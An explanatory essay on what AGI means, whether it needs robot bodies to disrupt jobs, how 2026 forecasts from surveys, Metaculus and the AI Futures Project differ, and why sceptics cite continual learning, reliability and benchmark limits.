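# How Far Away Is AGI, and Would It Need Robots to Disrupt the Economy?

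## What counts as AGI, and does it need a body?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence that matches skilled humans across most kinds of work, rather than only at one task such as playing chess or recognising faces. Researchers have argued about its meaning for more than two decades. The argument reached a wider public in September 2026, when OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

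Many people think it is too early to argue about machines taking our jobs, let alone running the planet, because computers that can think like us are a long way off and robots that can do what a builder or a nurse does are even further off. Parts of this view may well be right, but it combines several claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### From capability to disruption

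The view depends on a chain of four steps. First, someone has to build an AI that can do the work (capability). Second, if the work involves moving or handling things, the AI needs robots with good enough hands and sensors (bodies). Third, firms have to buy the systems, install them and trust them with real tasks (deployment). Disruption comes last, when employment, wages and output change quickly or when control over important decisions passes to machines.

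Any of these steps can fail while the others succeed. An AI might draft contracts as well as any lawyer while no robot can change a hospital bed. Robot bodies can also be ready before the AI that controls them, and to some extent that is the case now. In the published debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR observes that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, which are not very useful yet. She suspects that their "brains" limit them more than their bodies do. Her opponent, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, gives an example in which deployment was the slow step. Six years earlier, he had watched delivery robots from the company Starship carry lunches around a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a good deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

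Wide deployment need not bring mass job losses either. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), cites a European Central Bank survey in which the firms that used AI most deeply were more likely to be adding staff. But it also notes that young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI have fared worse than expected.

So one slow step is enough to make a sceptic right about the timing, but only if there is no way around it. If robots are late, for instance, people can do the physical work. Cotra and Lee discuss AI-directed human labour, in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's moment-to-moment instructions. Lee doubts that capable robots are near, but still thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything that people do at a reasonable cost. Even if every step is slow, it doesn't follow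 that discussion now is premature, since some preparations take decades too.

### The machines in question

The systems behind the recent claims are language models, neural networks that learn by predicting the next word in a passage of text. The task is simple, but Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a model has to acquire grammar and considerable knowledge of the world to do it well. An agent is a language model that can act as well as answer. The software around it lets it open files, browse the web or run a program, look at the result and then choose its next action.

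Researchers often measure AI agents by their time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. 虎嗅网 reports one case in which the horizon falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. Employers who need work to be right nearly every time should therefore be cautious about a long horizon at 50%.

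A robot senses its surroundings and acts on them physically. An AI with such a body is "embodied", and the category is wider than humanoid machines. *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* (Sexton, 2025) includes self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Many newer robots use vision-language models, which join a language model to software that encodes camera images. Engineers also train neural networks called robot foundation models on broad data, then adapt them to control robots in particular tasks.

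Sometimes, however, a human rather than an AI controls the robot from a distance, which is called teleoperation. A video of a teleoperated robot folding shirts is good evidence of what the robot's hands can do, but it doesn't show whether an AI could direct them.

### Three meanings of AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), he meant systems that rival the human brain and can be used in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Many people now use it for something far more intelligent than any human, but generality and level of intelligence are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can't do anything else, and the first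 large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Based on this distinction, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived when machines began to have language.

For jobs and for human control, a different ambiguity matters more, namely what kinds of work the AI must be able to do.

In the most modest sense in use, AGI is AI that can do all desk work, meaning all work that a person can do entirely through a computer. Most research definitions come close to this. In the DeepMind paper *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues hold that the ability to perform physical tasks makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI. They also don't require deployment, because legal and social obstacles could then keep a capable system from qualifying. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed a scale in 2025 with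 five levels of generality. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports it, the top level covers the full range of human cognitive tasks, with no mention of physical ones.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) offer the most exact definition in *A Definition of AGI*. A system counts as AGI once its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They adapt the test batteries that psychologists use on people, divide them among ten abilities such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and give each ability a tenth of the marks. GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. They deliberately leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not its "actuators or sensors". They warn that the score measures general mental ability, not specialised know-how, and does not directly predict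 automation.

A second definition of AGI also requires the ability to do all physical work. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this "Physical AGI" and defines it as a system that combines broad understanding with reliable action and can solve unfamiliar real-world problems, across many domains, about as well as capable humans. One of Lee's examples shows the difference. An AI that can do all desk work could plan a neighbourhood's fibre-optic network, order the cable and book the crew, but it would need a body to move through a crawl space and connect the fibres. That body would also have to cope with crawl spaces nobody has mapped.

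The most demanding of the three meanings is self-sufficient AI, a milestone Cotra (2026) proposed in *Self-sufficient AI* because she found arguments over whether "we already have AGI" unproductive. It means AI systems together with the mines, factories, power plants and robots they would need to maintain themselves and grow in number without any human work, mental or physical. The task that sets it apart is keeping new computer chips coming, from the quartz mine to the finished wafer, after every person has gone. An AI that could do every job in that process might still fail because nobody had built enough robots or put them in the right places. Self-sufficiency therefore depends partly on deployment, unlike the other two meanings. Cotra and Lee differ by decades over when it might come.

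OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", wording that is still on the company's website. It is unclear whether this includes the work of roofers and care assistants. If it does, whether a system confined to a computer qualifies could depend on whether one counts work by wages, hours or occupations. The company now appears to put less weight on the term, judging by the new principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 (heise online, *OpenAI redefines its mission*, 2026).

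People switch between these meanings of AGI without noticing. Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, about a conference panel whose moderator defined AGI as "AIs that can do everything humans can do" and asked who thought it more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight people raised their hands, but Cotra didn't. Taken literally, that definition includes physical work such as fitting a boiler. It seems doubtful that all those investors and technologists meant to include such work, and Cotra tells the story to show how watered down the concept has become.

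### Whether intelligence itself needs a body

Even if a definition of AGI doesn't mention a body, a system might still need one to become generally intelligent. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) proposes this as a hypothesis, mainly because the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent, humans and other animals, all have bodies. It adds that human behaviour is evolutionarily continuous with that of octopuses and chimpanzees, and suggests that language models may so far show only a simulated general intelligence.

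Ma and Narayanan (2026) reply in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that intelligence needs grounding, a connection between symbols and the things they stand for. They argue that a body provides grounding but is not the only possible source.

Animals show that intelligence can arise in bodies, but not that it requires them. The same reasoning would make metabolism a requirement too. There is also some newer evidence against the need for a body. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into an unfamiliar interactive environment with no instructions in words, so it must explore and work out the goal for itself. According to the AGI Society, Astra, which has no body, scored 62.7% under the standard test set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Advocates of embodiment stress this kind of learning by trial. They can fairly answer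 that a simulated world is a simple one, or that acting in a simulation is already a limited form of embodiment. But if a virtual body is enough, the requirement no longer ties AGI to progress in robotics and does not support the everyday view. Some cognitive tasks may still need knowledge that only physical experience can provide, a narrower possibility that *Levels of AGI* also allows.

### In the laboratory and in the field

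A forecast date for AGI can also refer to either the first working system or its widespread use. In the 2023 essay *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?*, Steve Newman asks whether we "have AGI" once a single human-level intelligence takes up an entire data centre, or only once a factory owner can phone in an order for a thousand affordable android workers. He lists ten ways in which a first working system may fall short of the second condition, including cost, availability, reliability, the need for human help, physical bodies and adoption.

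Newman uses cost trends to estimate how many years the gap could last. He assumes that computing hardware gives about 27% more performance per dollar each year and that AI algorithms double in efficiency every nine months. Over two years, hardware improves by a factor of 1.27², or about 1.6, and algorithms by a factor of 2^(24/9), or about 6.3, so together they cut the cost roughly tenfold. An AI worker that costs $1,000 an hour, which Newman regards as a laboratory curiosity, would need three such cuts, or six years, to reach $1 an hour. These trends date from 2023, and he does not promise that they will continue. The starting price is also unknown. If the first system cost $10 an hour, it would reach $1 in only two years.

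Adoption can be slower than any of this. Newman quotes a paper that found little effect on radiologists' jobs 11 years after a breakthrough in image recognition seemed to threaten them, and he notes that many industries still used fax machines in 2023.

Software can spread from the laboratory faster than robots, though, because once it works, its owner can copy it to any computer with the capacity to run it. Robots have to be manufactured, delivered and repaired, and Lee allows 10 to 20 years between a fully capable humanoid prototype and hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots. Newman writes that a few expert-level systems in one laboratory might be enough to help design a biological weapon, but he ties massive economic change to many millions of systems, which "probably need physical bodies". Most of the disagreement between sceptics and their opponents is about whether those systems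 would need bodies.

### A plumbing firm without a plumber

Suppose an AI can run a plumbing firm's office. It answers the phone, judges from customers' photos which jobs are urgent, sends quotes, orders parts, pays the staff and files the tax return, but it cannot fix a pipe. Suppose it can also do any other desk job equally well, since an AI that could run only this one office would not be AGI in any sense.

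| Meaning of AGI | Physical work required? | Does the office AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can do all desk work | No | Yes |
| The mind of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No | Probably, if it also passes the tests of memory and perception |
| Better than humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not stated | Depends on how one counts work |
| Physical AGI (*Physical AI*) | Yes | No |
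| Self-sufficient AI (Cotra) | Yes, with enough machines in place | No |

Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The office AI doesn't meet that definition either. It may still replace the firm's receptionist and bookkeeper without any robots, while the plumbers keep their jobs.

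Current systems do not yet run such an office dependably. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which 吴 (Wu) (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, describes as closer to real office processes than the tests on which the model does well. In San Francisco, an AI that ran a small shop on its own fell behind with the rent, approved staff leave without judgement and, by 虎嗅网's account, lost $62,000 in its first four months.

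## When do forecasters expect AGI?

Forecasts published in 2026 put the arrival of AGI anywhere between the present and the end of the century. The range is wide partly because forecasters define AGI differently, and partly because those who share a definition disagree about how soon it will be met. When a headline gives only a year, readers can't tell which of these reasons explains why it differs from other forecasts.

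### The main forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, in both cases assuming that AGI comes before 2100. The institute regularly polls AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders, along with superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. It held this survey in April and May. It counts a system as AGI if customers can buy it, it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panel members forecast when most of them will agree that such a system exists.

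The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts on a model of AI research and its members' judgement. By AGI it means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Many of its forecasts concern an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Brendan Halstead was more cautious in August, giving it a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All the group's dates are now conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Until August, its members had not agreed on whether to allow for governments slowing AI down.

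Kokotajlo's simplest calculation starts from his estimate that AI already makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast. That is a gain of 1 over working without AI, and he estimates that this gain doubles every five months. He puts the Automated Coder at a speed-up of 20, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings, which is 21 months, from August 2026 to about May 2028. A study by METR found a present speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought these figures too low. Starting from 1.2 delays the result by a year. A doubling time of ten months delays it by nearly two years. The evidence for five months comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who the group suspects overestimate how much AI helps them.

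Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two questions about when AGI will arrive. In late October 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and 8 November 2030 for the first "general" one. An early version of the weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, requires a single system to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and to work out what ambiguous sentences refer to. The same system must also match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play.

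AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same odds for the automation of every occupation by 2098.

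Companies also set targets, but these don't tell us how likely they are to succeed. A news summary on The Gentle Light reports that OpenAI has an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that Altman said the company might miss it. Such a system would do one demanding kind of desk work, which falls short of AGI by any of the usual definitions.

In an October 2026 poll, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer was therefore three to five years, or around 2030. However, 52.4% said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. The poll deserves less weight than the larger surveys because its sample is small.

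| Forecast | Date | What has to exist | Physical work? | Conditions | Who was asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AI on sale that beats top-tenth professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times human cost | No | AGI arrives before 2100 | Standing panel of experts and superforecasters |
| AI Futures Project, Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, April) | AI that a leading AI company values above all its human software engineers | No | Progress as fast as technically feasible (stated in August) | The group's own forecasters |
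| Metaculus, weaker question | September 2027 | One system that passes a set of language, mathematics and game tests | No | None | About 1,800 users |
| Metaculus, stricter question | November 2030 | One system that passes harder tests, including a robotic one | Yes, one assembly task | None | About 1,900 users |
| AI Impacts in Portfolio, tasks | 2042 | Machines able to do every task better and more cheaply | Yes | Science continues undisrupted; adoption not required | 1,580 published AI researchers |
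| AI Impacts in Portfolio, occupations | 2098 | Machines able to do every occupation better and more cheaply | Yes | As for tasks | The same survey |
| OpenAI's target in The Gentle Light | March 2028 | An automated AI researcher | No | A goal the company may miss | The company itself |
| Cybernews poll in Playtech | Around 2030 | AI as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | No | None | 103 AI researchers |

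### What a median leaves out

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. Most headlines use only the panel's conditional forecast, which gives dates on the assumption that AGI does arrive by then. On that assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives before the end of 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%.

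| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 0.8 × 100% = 80% |

The overall chance passes 50% between 2050 and 2065. A straight line between those two points gives 2057, about seven years after the headline date. This estimate is approximate because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

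The distribution also has a long tail, with a good deal of the probability far beyond the median. On these figures, AGI has a one in five chance of arriving by 2039 and the same chance of not arriving this century. The same answers could therefore be used to claim that experts don't expect AGI before 2050 or to argue for having safeguards ready by 2039.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points instead of a median year for this reason. It sums up the group's survey data as a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. A wide range can reflect each expert's own uncertainty as well as disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each of these accounted for about half the variation in the institute's forecasts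 across all questions.

### Definitions or facts?

Doubts about robots can't explain the institute's date of 2050, because its definition covers only the non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations. An expert who expected no useful robots this century could still give an early year. Experts who give late years must expect desk work to be hard to automate to the required standard, or expect automating it to remain too expensive.

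Forecasts depend heavily on the standard AI has to meet, though. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. They project that, if the trends continue, leading language models will complete most text-based tasks at a "minimally sufficient" level 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. This is compatible with AGI in 2050, because "minimally sufficient" is a much lower standard than outperforming the best tenth of professionals in every office job, and many office jobs include tasks that aren't text-based.

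Metaculus's stricter question requires a robot. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the system must demonstrate at least once that it can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from human-readable instructions, using suitable robotic hardware. It must also average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions and pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges are told to expose it as a machine.

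The median for this question is 38 months later than for the weaker one. This question adds a robot task, but its conversation test and exam questions are also harder. If those alone would take at least as long as the weaker question's tests, the robot task accounts for at most 38 months of delay, and perhaps much less. Success with a model car on a table would also be weak evidence that a robot could do a plumber's work in a house it has never seen.

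The stricter question includes a robot, yet its median is 20 years earlier than that of the institute's desk-work definition. Part of this gap again comes from the standard, since a few set tests are easier to pass than every office occupation. But the date for AI Impacts' question on tasks is also eight years earlier than the institute's, even though its standard is higher. It includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while the institute allows them to cost five times as much.

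The wording of AI Impacts' milestone makes it easier to reach in two ways. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), respondents had to "think feasibility, not adoption", whereas the institute requires a product on the market and a majority of the panel to be convinced. Machines also need only outperform human workers, not the best tenth of them. But these two differences probably don't outweigh the added difficulty of physical work, which AI Impacts' milestone includes. It is more likely that the two groups disagree about the pace of progress, or that people give unstable answers to such questions.

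AI Impacts' own results point to unstable answers. Its questions on tasks and occupations use almost the same test, as VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* explains. In both, unaided machines must do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation by the time they can do every task. But in the 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the date for occupations was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for tasks. At the 10% level, the gap was ten years, 2037 against 2027. In the latest round, the gap at the median was 56 years.

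The survey paper gives no firm explanation for why the gap is so large, although it suggests that differences in definition and phrasing may contribute. The gap is unlikely to come from different people answering each question, because AI Impacts gave participants random subsets of the questions, at least in 2022. Perhaps "every task" makes AI researchers think of benchmarks, while "every occupation" makes them think of jobs like midwife or judge. Anyone citing the survey for the views of AI researchers should quote both dates.

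The choice of respondents also affects the forecasts. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than people at the leading companies. AI Impacts thinks company researchers are probably under-represented in its survey, because it invites researchers who have published at six major venues, where those companies now publish less. About 10% of those invited responded. Both factors may make the survey's dates somewhat too late, while Metaculus's dates may be too early if people who are excited about AI are keener to forecast it.

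### Track records

Forecasts for 2050 can't be checked yet, but some earlier predictions about AI can. Many of those about specific tests underestimated how fast AI would improve. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems did it in July 2025.

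The institute's 2026 panel had a similar experience within weeks. It forecast the longest time horizon that an AI would reach on software tasks, at an 80% success rate, by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which meant that more than four fifths of the expected rise had already happened.

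Forecasts of AGI have mostly moved earlier. AI Impacts' date for when AI could do all tasks was 2061 in 2016, about 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. Its date for all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116 and then to 2098 over the last three rounds. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five groups of experts and found that all five had shortened their estimates, although none seemed especially reliable. Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that the older forecasts were too late, but the new ones could turn out to be too early.

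Two of the median dates that Metaculus forecasters gave for weakly general AI have already passed. The median on *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) was 2050 in early 2020 and later October 2042. About a year after that, it had dropped to January 2026, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported. January 2026 passed and the question stayed open. In December 2024 the median was 14 October 2026, which has also passed.

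These misses are limited evidence against the forecasters. A median leaves half the probability for later dates, and the December 2024 forecast gave a one-in-four chance of a date after May 2029. The question also resolves only after a public demonstration or a confident statement from the developers, so it could stay open simply because nobody has put one system through all four tests. In late October 2026, the forecast still gave about a one-in-four chance of a date before 23 September, which suggests that some users think an existing system qualifies or haven't updated their forecasts.

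The median forecast on Metaculus' stricter question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), was April 2030 in February 2025. It had moved to September 2032 by March 2026, then back to November 2030 by October.

*AI 2027* also overestimated the speed of progress, though not by much so far. When the AI Futures Project compared its scenario with events in August 2026, it found progress running at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted speed. It also admitted that some predictions were simply wrong. China had not consolidated its AI projects, and leading American companies had not reached the predicted level of security. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo calculates that at 60% of that speed, it would arrive in early 2028.

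The scenario's authors never all agreed on its date. In episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explains that the date was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's median for a similar but somewhat stronger coding milestone was 2030, while the group's model gave December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. According to The Gentle Light, the authors later moved their date for autonomous coding to the early 2030s and named 2034 as a possible date for superintelligence. Some readers took this as a retreat from short timelines, but a few months into 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his coding date closer again, to mid-2028.

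Forecasters have therefore tended to predict that AI would pass particular tests later than it did and, at least on Metaculus, to expect a system that combines several abilities too early. We would expect both errors if AI improves faster on tests than in general competence. 80,000 Hours (2025) observed that the debate has moved from whether AGI was possible this century to whether it is a few years or 30 years away.

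## Why do some researchers think AGI is further off?

Sceptics have several reasons to think that AI could take decades to master even desk work, and none of these reasons depends on robots. They made most of these arguments in 2025 or earlier, when AI was much weaker, and some of them now expect AGI sooner than they did then. They have mostly kept their arguments but changed how much they think those arguments matter.

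### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show by tidying up transcripts, picking out clips and co-writing essays. He rated them five out of ten, but was more bothered that they didn't improve with practice. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, whereas anything a model picked up about his taste was lost when the session ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. If AI progress stopped there, he thought, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

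Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. A neural network stores information in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. Developers adjust the weights before they release a model, and a user's praise or criticism doesn't change them. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the publication Transformer, training the network on new material later tends to make it suddenly lose much of what it had learned. The human brain has a separate system, the hippocampus, that stores new memories quickly without overwriting old ones.

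Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, met a related problem in October 2025 while writing unusual software. Willison (2025) quotes his complaint that the models had "so many cognitive deficits". They kept misinterpreting his code because they had memorized the usual ways of programming too well. Karpathy thought at the time AGI was about a decade away.

In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) doubts that more training data would solve the problem. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel's objection is that most jobs involve many such small tasks every day, and it isn't worth building a training programme for each one, based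 on details like how one laboratory prepares its slides. He also noticed that AI companies were paying for practice environments in which models learn to use Excel or a web browser. He argued that this spending would make little sense if the companies expected their models to learn on the job soon.

One reply is that models may not need to learn as people do. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes AI companies' bet. If an employee becomes useful after six months, perhaps a model could hold six months of experience in its context window, the material it can consider at one time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a similar view. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a summary by the blogger Zvi (2026), reports that Amodei places this kind of learning somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning.

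Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, replied to Patel that the difference between human and AI learning is one of degree. People mostly learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, can do much the same. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each example, but Greenblatt pointed out that it was improving at both.

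Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. That doesn't seem to have happened. In late November, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still held that models were less productive at work because they learned poorly. Yet he no longer expects this to delay AGI for long. In 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as well as a person by 2032. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, because he thinks automated AI researchers will soon remove the remaining obstacles. Someone who co-wrote *AI 2027* had made that argument in reply to his original essay. In December 2025 Patel found it very implausible, because he doubted that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover the method that had escaped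 human researchers for decades.

### Whether language models are the right design

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong approach to AGI. Text records only part of what people know about the world, and a system that learns to predict words may learn how people describe events without learning how events unfold. LeCun wants to build systems that learn a "world model", which they can use to predict the results of their actions and plan ahead. If he is right, larger language models will not lead to AGI, and when it arrives depends on inventions whose timing nobody can predict. The French publication Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still considered language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

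The AI researcher François Chollet has given a related warning that unlimited experience can produce systems with hardly any power to generalise. Ramani and Wang quote him in a 2023 essay that collects reasons for doubt. A student who solves a new kind of problem after two examples has shown an ability to generalise that a machine with two million examples has not. Patel estimates that today's models are about a millionth as efficient as a human during training. Optimists answer that a company trains a model once and then spreads the cost over billions of conversations. What matters to the user is how well the model learns within a conversation, and that has been improving.

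The results in mathematics are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the design argument. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that a model in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2024 it could solve almost no problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 it could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions. Patel says this took 88 hours. If language models could only repeat what people had already written, they should have failed long before reaching these results.

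A weaker version of the argument is still defensible. The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that AI is starting to automate proof, but sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or find whole new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI has apparently solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. They can both be right, since solving a problem and seeing that it is worth solving are different skills. LeCun's claim is also becoming harder to test, because developers now add reinforcement learning and software tools to their language models. If such a system reached AGI, people could argue about whether it still counted as a language model.

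### Reliability and time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence for short timelines. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then has an AI agent attempt each task and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that rate is 50%. METR estimates it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for the preview of Anthropic's Mythos it tested in 2026.

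Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects that an employer can't do much with a worker who succeeds half the time. In a simple model, an agent completes half of all 12-hour tasks and is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. It would complete 80% of tasks that take just under four hours, but to reach 99% it would have to keep to tasks of about ten minutes. Real agents can do worse, since 虎嗅网's figure for 80% success is only 70 minutes.

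The best reply to Marcus is that unreliable work can still be valuable if someone can check it with little effort. An agent that succeeds half the time has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. If a computer can tell which attempt worked, as automatic tests often can for software, the failures waste only computing time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 essay, predicts that by the end of that year the 50% horizon will be years or even decades for fairly difficult software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. Repeated attempts only help if they fail for different reasons, because an agent that misunderstands the task may misunderstand it five times. They also don't help when checking takes as long as doing the work, or when the first mistake is expensive, as an error in a filed tax return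 can be.

Marcus has not moved much either. In September 2026, according to Expansión, he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

METR regards time-horizon measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models now exceed that. In March 2026 it also changed some modelling assumptions, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. Even a perfect measurement would apply only to the kind of task METR uses. The gap between Redwood's decades and METR's hours suggests that an agent doesn't have one time horizon for all work.

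### Why a high score doesn't prove general competence

The benchmarks that AI has mastered fastest set hard but clear problems with answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models on very similar problems. Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that companies have spent billions of dollars paying doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and example answers for exactly the skills that benchmarks test. This progress is real, but companies have to pay again for each new skill, whereas a person who had learned as much mathematics as Astra could also learn to run an office.

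Tasks that are easy to check can still be hard for AI to learn. It is easy to see whether an AI has ordered the right item from a website or submitted a tax return, yet AI has improved much more slowly at using a computer than at writing code. Patel thinks this is partly because developers can't easily repeat such tasks. They can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program and have them all try to add the same feature, but if they sent a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitations of Gmail or Slack for practice, but that takes a lot of human work. Models' early training data also includes far less high-quality material about using a screen than it does text.

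Much office work is harder still to repeat or to check. Wiblin (2026) considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. He describes researchers' odd attempts to measure it, such as simulated vending machines and an "AI Village" whose agents organise live events. These experiments, like the struggling San Francisco shop, involve few cases and have no agreed scale, so nobody can draw a trend line through them as METR does for software. Amodei is more optimistic. According to Zvi, he gives a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, though one of his few remaining doubts is about tasks that are hard to verify.

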